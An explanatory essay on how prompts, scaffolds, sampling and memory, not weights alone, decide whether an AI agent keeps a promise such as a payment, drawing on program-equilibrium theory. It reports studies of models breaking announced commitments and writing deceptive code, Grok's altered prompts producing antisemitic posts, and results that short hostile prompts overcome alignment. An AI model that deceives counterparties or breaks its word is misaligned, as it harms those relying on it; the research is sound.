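# Why weights alone do not fix an AI agent's behaviour: prompts, scaffolds, sampling and memory

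## The parts of a deployed agent and what a promise asks of them

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a trained neural network writes text and ordinary software turns that text into actions. The network uses its weights, which are numbers learned in training, to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). The weights do nothing until a person or firm, called the operator, deploys them. The operator puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of every conversation. It also wraps the network in code, called the scaffold or harness, that feeds it text and runs its tools. People often call this whole system "the model", which does little harm until the agent makes a promise to somebody.

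Suppose a buyer's agent writes to a seller that if 1,000 units arrive by Friday, it will pay $50,000 the same day, whatever price other sellers then offer. The last clause is meant to cover the case where a competitor offers the same goods for less on Friday morning, when the buyer could save money by refusing the delivery or haggling over the invoice. The seller has to ship first, so it wants to know beforehand whether the agent would pay even then. Knowing which model the agent runs on helps, but the model is only one of several things that determine whether it will pay.

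### One step of the agent

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the working cycle of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and a purchasing agent goes through the same cycle. When the warehouse system reports 1,000 units on Friday, the scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the correspondence with the seller, any notes from memory and the warehouse report. The weights use this context to produce a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats until the output is complete. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a language model abstractly as a random function from a prompt to a distribution over texts, and the response as a sample from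 that distribution.

No money has moved yet. The scaffold checks whether the output is an ordinary message or contains a tool call, such as an instruction to the payment system to send $50,000 to the seller. If there is a call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without calling a tool. The scaffold may also save information to memory, a store it can use to add that information to a later context.

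The network carries nothing over from one step to the next. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, count this statelessness among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, and Codex deals with it by resending the conversation history with each request. A long history eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, so Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length. The promise to the seller therefore reaches Friday's step only as text that the scaffold has kept and supplied. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a privacy rule in the memory store is inactive unless the scaffold retrieves it into the current context, and the same is true of a promise stored in a database that nobody queries on Friday.

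### Six inputs and the people who control them

The agent's conduct at any step can be written as a function:

*a* = F(W, S, C, R, M, O)

Here *a* is the action, W the weights, S the system prompt and C the scaffold code, including the list of tools it may run. R covers the sampling settings, the random seed and the numerical details of the computation. M is the memory, and O is input from outside, such as messages, price quotes and tool outputs. A deployment's configuration consists of W, S, C, R and the starting value of M.

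Other authors divide the agent along similar lines. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide it into the weights and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and say that the two jointly determine behaviour. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also combines a model's policy with a scaffold's policy, but assigns tools to the environment. For a promise, tools are better split between C and O. Permission to use the payment system belongs in C because the operator grants it, while the payment system's reply belongs in O because a bank sends it.

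Randomness gets its own letter for a similar reason. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) model a coding agent as a mapping from data and a random term to a result, holding the model, tools and runtime settings fixed. With the random term as an input, F returns one action for each set of input values. An observer who does not know the seed can only assign a probability to each action.

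| Part | Who sets it | How often it can change |
|---|---|---|
| W, weights | The developer trains them; the operator chooses which model to call | Rarely under one model name; at once if the operator switches models |
| S, system prompt | The operator, sometimes with text from the provider | At any time, even between steps |
| C, scaffold | The operator, or the firm whose agent software the operator uses | With every software update |
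| R, sampling and numerics | The operator picks settings; the hosting provider picks defaults and hardware | Settings at any time, the random draws at every token |
| M, memory | The scaffold writes it, the operator can edit it, and other people's messages end up in it | At every step |
| O, outside inputs | Rival sellers, databases, the bank, and the seller too | At every step |

The weights are the steadiest of the six parts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its documentation that from the 4.6 generation onward each model name refers to one fixed set of weights, and that a new version gets a new name. Some names for its earlier models pointed to the latest version, so an operator could keep the same name and get different weights. Anthropic also warns that the infrastructure around fixed weights, including the request router and the safety classifiers, can change over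 time. Defaults can change too. According to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic changed the default value of top_p, a setting that cuts off the least likely tokens before the draw, from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models at once, which gave operators who had never touched the setting a slightly different R.

Prompts and scaffolds change far more often than weights, sometimes by accident. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes, none of them to the weights. From March 4 to April 7, 2026, the model reasoned for less time by default. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. A line added to the system prompt stayed there for four days. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and an outsider who knew only the model's name would have had even less chance of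 noticing them.

Sometimes an agent's code assembles the system prompt at startup, so there may be no ready-made document to hand over. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such agent, OpenDev, whose code checks a condition for each section against the current environment, sorts the sections that pass by priority and joins them. S is then partly an output of C. A fault in C can also bring back instructions that the operator believes are gone. In July 2025 an update to code upstream of Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. During that time the bot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). If the same fault had affected a purchasing agent, the seller would have had no warning.

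The last row of the table lists people with an interest in the result. A rival seller controls its own quote and can message the agent. In the simulated workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, although only the person they owed it to was entitled to release them.

### What a fact about the weights settles

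If the weights are fixed at a known value *w*, Friday's action is F(*w*, S, C, R, M, O), where the other five inputs can still vary. A claim about *w* alone determines the action only if it holds for every value those five inputs could take.

No weights can literally meet that condition for a payment, because a scaffold that discards every payment call will not pay, whatever text the network produces. Weights cannot guarantee a promise to refrain from paying either, since a scaffold can send money without running the network. A useful claim about weights therefore states the range of conditions it covers. For example, it might say that with this scaffold and this access to the bank, the model writes the payment call whatever rival quotes or third-party messages it receives. A developer could widen the range by training a model to keep its word under nearly any prompt. The seller would then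 have less to check, but would still have to learn what the scaffold does with the call.

The weights still matter. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent formed a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, so changing the weights changed the conduct. But the same model, with the same weights, also ranged from perfect honesty in one game to near-total deviation from its announcements in another. Both results come from games with stylised payoffs and don't measure how often purchasing agents break their promises, but they show that knowing which model an agent uses is not enough to predict whether it will keep its word.

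CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that users of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, found it refused to criticise the ruling party. The refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently. CSET attributes the difference to a layer around the network that filtered or rewrote its responses. It judges that an agent's scaffold can affect behaviour as much as the model does.

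### Actions, rules and probabilities

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the study of multi-agent systems, in which a commitment has six elements: a debtor, a creditor, an action, a triggering condition, a time window and a way for the debtor to be let off. In the promise to the seller, the buyer's agent is the debtor and the seller is the creditor. The action is releasing $50,000, the trigger is the arrival of 1,000 units by Friday, and the window closes at the end of that day. The promise includes no way out, so presumably only the seller can waive it. The trigger does not depend on rival prices, which is what the phrase "whatever price other sellers then offer" means.

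Tang and colleagues also point out that some promises, which they call empty commitments, are void when the agent makes them. An agent that promises to pay on Friday cannot do so if it has no access to the bank or if nothing starts it that day. Whether a commitment is empty depends entirely on the configuration, and the model can write the promise just as fluently either way.

How much a promise constrains F depends on the promise's form. A commitment to an action requires only that *a* be the payment on Friday. A commitment to a conditional rule covers many possible Fridays. For every outside input *o* in which 1,000 units have arrived on time, F(W, S, C, R, M, *o*) must be the payment, whether the rival quote is $49,000 or $20,000. The seller will observe only one of those Fridays. If the agent pays on a day without rival offers, it has kept its promise, but the seller has learned almost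 nothing about what it would have done on a day with one. A rule can also take the other party's program as its input, as in program equilibrium, a concept the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

Because a sampler draws the tokens, an honest operator may be able to commit only to a probability of payment, say at least 99% over the random draws for every such *o*. One missed payment would break a rule that the agent always pays, but it doesn't refute a 99% commitment, which allows for one miss in a hundred. A seller who makes a single delivery therefore cannot tell from the outcome which kind of agent it dealt with.

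### Why credibility is valuable and words are weak evidence

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. It calls the commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. This test is too weak for the seller, because any promise made to a gullible seller would pass it. Here, a commitment is credible when the counterparty, the party to whom it is made, has good reason to expect the agent to keep it.

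A made-up example shows the value of such a reason. Suppose goods that cost the seller $40,000 to supply are worth $60,000 to the buyer, the agreed price is $50,000, and the goods cannot be recovered once shipped. The trade would leave each side $10,000 better off. If the seller puts the chance of payment at *p*, shipping is worthwhile only when *p* × $50,000 exceeds $40,000, so *p* must be above 0.8. A seller who can justify no more than 0.7 expects to lose $5,000 and does not ship. Both sides then lose their $10,000 gain, even if the agent would have paid, so an honest buyer has its own reasons to let the seller check the agent. Hammond and colleagues add that the same ability can also be used for harm, because whoever can make credible promises can often make credible threats.

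The easiest thing for the buyer to offer is a more emphatic promise. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. According to the theory summarised in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), such messages can be empty, but they can carry information when the two sides' interests are close enough. The seller in the earlier example starts with an estimate of 0.7 that the buyer will pay. If agents that will pay and agents that will not both send the promise every time, receiving it leaves the estimate at 0.7. If half of the agents that will not pay hold back from promising, the estimate rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82, and the truck leaves. How much the promise should raise the estimate therefore depends on how often agents that will not pay promise anyway. Experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that this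 frequency varies too much between situations to be treated as a fixed property of a model. *When Agents Lie* also reports that, in the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a plan the agent had already written down in private. In the one-shot games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models broke public promises for their own gain, though the experimenters had assigned those promises to them.

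Sincerity would not be enough either. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own model, and she concedes that an agent's model of itself may be wrong. This is a particular problem for a language-model agent, because it makes the promise in Monday's context but has to pay in Friday's, which may contain a new system prompt, a shortened history and a tempting quote. Leskelä's example of a commitment mechanism is the driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. An operator who can rewrite the agent's instructions on Thursday night has not given up control in this way.

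Sellers usually rely on reputation, and a record of prompt payment is better evidence than any message. A human trader's record belongs to the same person who will decide whether to pay on Friday, whereas an agent's record belongs to a configuration. A hundred payments made under last month's prompt and scaffold are evidence about this Friday only to the extent that those parts have stayed the same.

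## Why identical weights can play different strategies

A seller who cannot rely on an agent's record may ask to see the agent itself. Before language models existed, game theorists modelled this kind of openness with players who hand their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's code. A promise can then become credible without a court or a reputation, but only if the programs can read enough of the other player, and a language model's weights alone are not enough.

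### Programs that read each other's code

The standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the same table applies to the other player.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the opponent does. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

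In Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, each player submits a program instead of an action. The program takes the opponent's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could raise its payoff by changing only its own program. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives a program that solves the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise.

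Suppose both players submit this program. The codes match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, even a version that differs by one character, the comparison fails and the other player's program defects. The player who switched can then get at most 1, by defecting too. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even if the two never meet again.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's general theorem that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax value, the most it can secure when the others try to minimise its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that value is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Two programs that always defect are therefore also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible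 but not certain.

The two programs don't have to be identical, which matters in a trade, where buyer and seller have different jobs. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, each player's program checks that the other players have submitted the programs the plan calls for, and plays its part only if they have.

### Comparing only the weights

A hypothetical variation with the same payoffs shows what goes wrong when language-model agents can see only each other's weights. Both agents run the same weights. Each has a system prompt with instructions to compare a hash of the opponent's weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) with a hash of its own, cooperate if the hashes match and defect if they don't. Each agent gets 3 as long as both keep this prompt.

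One player now replaces its prompt with the word "defect" and leaves its weights unchanged. The hash of its weights stays the same, so the opponent's check succeeds and the opponent cooperates. The defector gets 5 and the opponent gets 0. Since 5 is more than 3, the original pair was not an equilibrium.

A better rule for comparing weights would not make cooperation stable, because a player can switch to defection by changing its prompt, which the opponent cannot see. The opponent's action therefore stays the same, and the player gains 2 by switching if the opponent cooperates, or 1 if the opponent defects. The only stable outcome is mutual defection, as in the original game.

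The new prompt doesn't have to work every time. If the model follows it with probability *q* and otherwise cooperates, the player earns 3 + 2*q* on average against a cooperating opponent, which is more than 3 for any *q* above zero. If the model never follows the prompt, the player can rewrite the scaffold to submit "defect" whatever the model outputs.

Comparing whole configurations restores the equilibrium. If each agent hashes the opponent's weights, prompt, scaffold, sampling settings and initial memory together, adding the word "defect" changes the hash. The opponent then defects, and the player who added the word gets a payoff of at most 1.

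This equilibrium tolerates a fair amount of error. Suppose each agent independently acts on the wrong answer with probability *δ*, sometimes defecting on a match and sometimes cooperating on a mismatch. Two matching agents then earn 3 − *δ* − *δ*² each, while a player who always defects against an agent running the check earns 1 + 4*δ*. Matching is better as long as *δ* is below about 0.37. An imperfect language model could therefore enforce the rule, provided its errors are random and its opponent has not learned to trigger them.

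The seller in the running example faces the same problem. With the values used earlier, a buyer gains $10,000 by paying and $60,000 by taking the goods without paying. If the seller ships whenever it sees the right weights, the buyer can gain an extra $50,000 by changing one line of a prompt, leaving aside lawsuits and lost future business.

### Agents that will never match exactly

The full configurations of two firms' agents will almost never match, because the agents hold different bank credentials and budgets, their prompts name different employers, and their memories change with every conversation. Cooper and colleagues note that the equality check is fragile even between people with the same intentions, because if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions defect against each other. A program that specifies its exact counterpart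 in advance doesn't need an identical copy, but it stops working at the counterpart's next software update.

Two networks with different weights can also act in the same way, because a network's parameters are a non-unique description of its behaviour (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). A check on weights alone can therefore reject agents that act alike, as well as accept agents that act differently. Comparing the behaviour itself would be better, but Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can work out from code how an arbitrary program will behave.

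Disclosure can also hurt the agent that discloses, because a buyer's prompt may contain the highest price it would accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war. Inspectors who could confirm that one country's army is strong would also learn where it is vulnerable. The country may therefore refuse the inspection, which may lead to a war that the information could have prevented. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses private information only to counterparts whose own programs meet the agreed conditions.

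#### Running the other program

A program that can run its opponent does not need to check whether their texts match exactly. Cooper and colleagues describe one such program, the ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019. It cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates if and only if the simulated opponent does.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each level has a chance *ε* of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. If *ε* is 0.05, it ends after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates. The program that simulated it cooperates in response, and so on up to the two programs playing the real game.

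With the payoffs above and *ε* at 0.05, a program that always defects earns only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against a FairBot. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability *c* earns

1 + 4*ε* + (3 − 5*ε*)*c* − (1 − *ε*)*c*².

For any *ε* up to 1/3, this is largest at *c* = 1, where it equals 3. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating, even if its code looks nothing like the FairBot's.

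Simulation would also expose the swapped prompt, because an agent instructed to defect would defect in the simulation too. But the simulation has to include the prompt the agent will actually use. A seller who runs the same public weights with a guessed prompt is testing a different agent. The simulation would also need the buyer's scaffold and memory, and convincing stand-ins for the warehouse and the bank. In Cooper and colleagues' construction, a program cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, but a language-model agent that noticed the delivery was fake might pay in the simulation and refuse on Friday.

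With three or more players, the simplest version may never finish running. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *ε*, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average, which is nearly two when *ε* is small, so the simulations multiply. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep the simulation goes. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so every level is closer to the end. With this shared randomness, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax value. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation-based programs cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared randomness. Applying their method to language models would require controlling the other agent's random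 draws as well as having a copy of its prompt.

#### Proving what the other program will do

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One agent, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches all proofs up to a set length and cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can therefore exploit it, whatever language the opponent's program is written in. The outcomes can be hard to foresee, and some designs that look cooperative defect on each other. Cooper and colleagues see a practical obstacle for agents built on large neural networks, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output.

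### The prompt as a program

Cooper and colleagues suggest that language models could serve as interpreters in these games, with prompts as the programs. An interpreter is software that carries out a program's instructions, as the Python interpreter does for Python scripts. On this view, knowing that two agents share the same weights is like knowing that two companies both use Python, which reveals very little about what their programs do. The comparison is loose because an ordinary interpreter follows its program exactly, while a trained model follows a prompt only approximately and brings tendencies of its own. Lin and colleagues therefore call language models approximate interpreters. In their method, a model reads an opponent's strategy as source code and writes a strategy in reply.

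Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs themselves. In each of ten meta-rounds, two agents each submitted a Python program that played ten rounds of a simpler game and could read the opponent's code while it ran. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The two games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can pick up coins of their own colour or take the other player's coins at that player's expense.

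Every agent in these matches ran on Kimi-K2, a model with public weights, and only the objective in the instructions differed. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used another model, GPT-4o, to label the strategies. According to its labels, the cooperative agents relied heavily on defences against exploitation. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most, and only they often used feints, which are pieces of code written mainly to mislead the reader. Identical weights produced different strategies, although the agents had been instructed to behave differently.

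Payoffs varied less than strategies. The deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones but did not substantially outperform their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which successful types of agent become more common. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

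A separate test measured how well models understand strategic code. Models were given each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Its error rates of 12% and 16% are well below the 37% that the made-up equilibrium could tolerate. But that limit assumes errors are random, and a feint is meant to cause them.

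In these games, the model's prompt stops mattering once the agent has submitted its program, which is useful to a counterparty. A buyer's agent could similarly write a short program that releases $50,000 when the warehouse confirms 1,000 units, and give that program control of the payment. The seller would then need to understand only the program and the system running it. If the agent instead decided afresh on Friday whether to pay, the seller would have much more to check.

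### What a prompt can do in theory

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompts can have complete control over what at least one fixed network computes. The network is a transformer, the type used in most language models. For every function that a computer can compute, there is a prompt that makes this one transformer compute it, for inputs of any length. In symbols, with Γ for the network, φ for the function, π for the prompt and *x* for the input,

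∃Γ ∀φ ∃π ∀*x*: Γ(π, *x*) = φ(*x*).

The proof constructs the network. Its prompt is a program in a small instruction language whose commands move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the symbol in the current cell, or halt. The network carries out the instructions in order and records each step in its output, which always contains enough information to determine the tapes' contents. The weights therefore contain nothing specific to any one program. A computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, needs on the order of *t* log *t* steps of output.

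A buyer using this network could write a prompt telling it to pay on delivery whatever rivals offer, or one telling it to pay only if no rival has offered a lower price. Both rules are computable, so the same weights can follow either. A seller who inspected only the weights could not tell which rule the buyer had chosen.

No company trains a network like this. Qiu and colleagues constructed its weights directly, and it always outputs the most probable token. They also assume that arithmetic is exact, or at least that its precision grows with the computation, and that the output can be as long as the computation requires. They simplify attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. The theorem disproves the general claim that fixed weights mean a fixed strategy, but it does not measure how easily a prompt can redirect a particular trained model. Training could still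 produce a model that ignores many prompts. The weights-only equilibrium fails under a much weaker condition, which is that at least one prompt causes defection.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use assumptions meant to describe trained models. They treat the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of two parts:

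P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and *α* is the share of the bad part before any prompt. Text that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ shifts the mixture towards P₋. On average, each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by at least *e*^*β*, where *β* measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. Enough such sentences will overcome any positive *α*, however small. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

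(1/*β*)(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's average behaviour to within *ε* of the bad part's level, or below it (this *ε* is a margin of error and has nothing to do with the FairBot's).

Wolf and colleagues suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*, based on experiments with Meta's Llama models. With *ε* at 0.1, the formula then gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences, even though the bad part's starting share, *α*, is only between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. A longer hostile prompt can overcome a standing instruction to behave well. When the researchers fed a Llama 2 chat model text showing bad behaviour, the model's own behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, and a default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

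These numbers are rough, because nobody can separate the two parts of a real model. Wolf and colleagues approximated P₋ with a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Their theorem also requires that the bad part exists, stays distinguishable as the text gets longer, and behaves badly after every prompt. If training removes a behaviour completely, *α* is zero and the theorem does not apply. The experiments scored single sentences from 2023 models for traits such as agreeableness. They did not test decisions like whether to send a payment after a week's correspondence.

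### Would a verified network be enough?

One argument is that verifying the network is enough if the agent binds itself to using that network, for example through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. This guards against a buyer who lets the seller inspect one network and then uses another. The argument is strongest for a network that turns a fixed set of observations directly into actions, such as one trained to play a board game. If the observations are genuine and the system carries out the network's chosen actions, little else remains to inspect.

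A language model accepts any text, so committing to particular weights does not fix the prompt. Suppose a payment contract on a blockchain accepted any decision that the agreed weights produced. The buyer could give those weights a forged note saying that only 900 units had arrived. To prevent this, the contract would have to fix the wording of the prompt, the source of the delivery report and the sampling settings. Verifying the weights might then be enough, but only because the contract had also fixed most of the rest of the configuration.

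The seller would also have to find out what the network does with the inputs the contract still allows. If only the number of units delivered can vary, the seller can test every realistic value. If the contract allows 1,000 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible inputs, and testing can cover only a tiny sample.

Training might also give a model a disposition to keep its word in almost any context. In the made-up game, even a tiny chance of defection broke the equilibrium, but the seller doesn't need an exact equilibrium. In the earlier example, it was willing to ship if the chance of payment was above 80%. If the weights guaranteed at least a 90% chance under every prompt the buyer could write, the seller could verify the weights and not worry about the prompt. This possibility is the strongest argument for relying on weights, and Qiu and colleagues'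 theorem doesn't rule it out.

Wolf and colleagues' results give this view some support, since a model with a smaller bad part needs a longer prompt to make it misbehave. They suggest that limiting prompt length might work as a guardrail. However, their formula gives a length that is enough to cause misbehaviour, and a shorter prompt may also be enough. A buyer that runs its own agent can also write a system prompt as long as the model accepts, unless somebody checks it. If the seller depends on that check, it is no longer relying on the weights alone.

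The evidence so far does not show dispositions that strong. Shi and colleagues found that a model's honesty can change from game to game. In another experiment, Kimi-K2 wrote exploitative programs when its instructions called for deception. Neither experiment used a model trained specifically to keep commitments, and such a model might do much better. The seller would still need assurance about how the model behaves under the worst prompt the buyer might choose, which a good average over test prompts doesn't provide.

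### The code a player shows and the code it runs

All of these games assume that the code a program reads is the code its opponent runs. Papers on them rarely explain how a player could know this. Critch and colleagues stipulate that each agent carries a valid copy of its own source code, and that the opponent receives that copy. Without this stipulation, a program that always defects could cheat by carrying the source code of one that always cooperates. Given a long enough search, DUPOC would prove that the displayed program cooperates, and would then cooperate and get 0. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency as a limitation of their study, and DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems were not capable of the transparency their model assumes.

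A buyer could give the seller its real weights, prompt and scaffold on Monday and run a different configuration on Friday. It could also run several agents and show the seller only one. The seller could use hashes to check whether the files had changed since Monday, but not whether the agent with access to the bank account was using them. A signature from the buyer would not prove this either, because the buyer could sign one version and run another. The seller needs evidence from something the buyer does not control, such as an independent host or hardware that signs a record of the code loaded on it.

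## System prompts and other standing instructions

The system prompt is the easiest part of an agent for a buyer to change. It is ordinary text, so an employee with access to it can alter the agent's behaviour by typing a sentence, without training a network or writing code. The sentence takes effect the next time the scaffold queries the model.

### Who outranks whom in the context

On Friday the model receives one long text with contributions from several parties. The model's provider may put its own instructions first. The operator's system prompt follows, and the scaffold may add other standing text, such as a company purchasing policy. Messages from the user, who might be the employee who ordered the goods, come next, followed by the seller's emails and the results of tool calls. Markers in the text show where each part begins and its writer's role.

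These parts can conflict, so developers train models to rank them. The usual order is provider, operator, user. Text from a tool or an outsider has no authority of its own, and the model should treat any instruction in it as information. OpenAI researchers published one training method in 2024. Some of its examples split a request into compatible pieces, place them at different levels and train the model to follow them all. Others contain a conflict, such as a user message telling the model to ignore its system prompt. There, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

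This ranking protects operators from strangers who try to take over their agents, but it does little for the seller, who is neither operator nor user and whose emails rank last. The agent's own promise is just an earlier message in their email exchange, so a new line in the system prompt can outrank it. Developers can train models to give outsiders some protection. Under Anthropic's published constitution, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation. A seller would still want to know how well such training holds up when an operator instructs the agent otherwise.

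The seller normally sees only the messages it exchanges with the agent, and the operator may have good reason to keep the rest of the context private. Asking the agent about its instructions may not help. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examined 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 companies. It found at least one technique for protecting a prompt from outsiders in the prompts of 35 companies, most of which relied solely on telling the model not to reveal the prompt.

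### The character a prompt selects

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer an explanation of why a few lines of instructions can have wide effects. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. To predict what a character in a story will say, it has to represent what that character believes and wants. The paper calls these simulated characters personas. Further training on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" then refines one of them, the helpful character chatbot users meet. According to the persona selection model, this character's traits largely account for how the AI system behaves.

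On this view, everything in the context is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose one prompt describes a purchasing clerk who is proud of the firm's reputation, and another a hard bargainer who never pays the first price. Neither prompt mentions the invoice for Friday's delivery, but the two characters would probably treat it differently, and so will a model that continues the text in character.

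Marks and colleagues base their account mainly on the effects of training, but some of their evidence covers prompts. They cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found patterns of activity inside networks that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. When researchers strengthen these patterns, the network shows the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all strengthen or weaken them. A prompt can therefore have some of the same effects as training while it stays in the context.

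xAI's chatbot Grok gave two public demonstrations in 2025. On May 14 its reply bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. The old instructions that a faulty update brought back in July included lines telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

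Both explanations come from a company with an interest in protecting its model's reputation, and outsiders could not rerun the bot to check them. Even if the explanations are right, the weights also mattered, because another model given the same July instructions might have been merely rude.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the character it simulates. At the other, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

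They illustrate this switching with a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them, or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The second character would be telling the truth as it knows it, but the system as a whole would still deceive the user. A purchasing agent might fail a seller in a similar way if one character makes a sincere promise on Monday and another refuses to keep it on Friday.

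An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that trained preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a human tosses a coin to choose between an easy probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads", which selected the probability problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations, the network before post-training (the training that follows text prediction) usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues think that several of the competing views could explain this result. They also expect that much heavier post-training could make their account less accurate, although they did not notice this happening during 2025.

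A developer who wants to keep a system prompt secret could train the model to say that it doesn't know the prompt or that it can't discuss it. Marks and colleagues recommend the second answer because, on their account, training a model to give a false one might make its character more willing to lie about other things.

### Promises under an instruction to maximise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models in six one-shot games with three, four or five players. In its Public Goods game, each player has five tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. The prompt gave the model its own public announcement, for example three tokens, and the other players' announcements, then asked for its actual choice. The study asked five times in each scenario and counted the most common answer.

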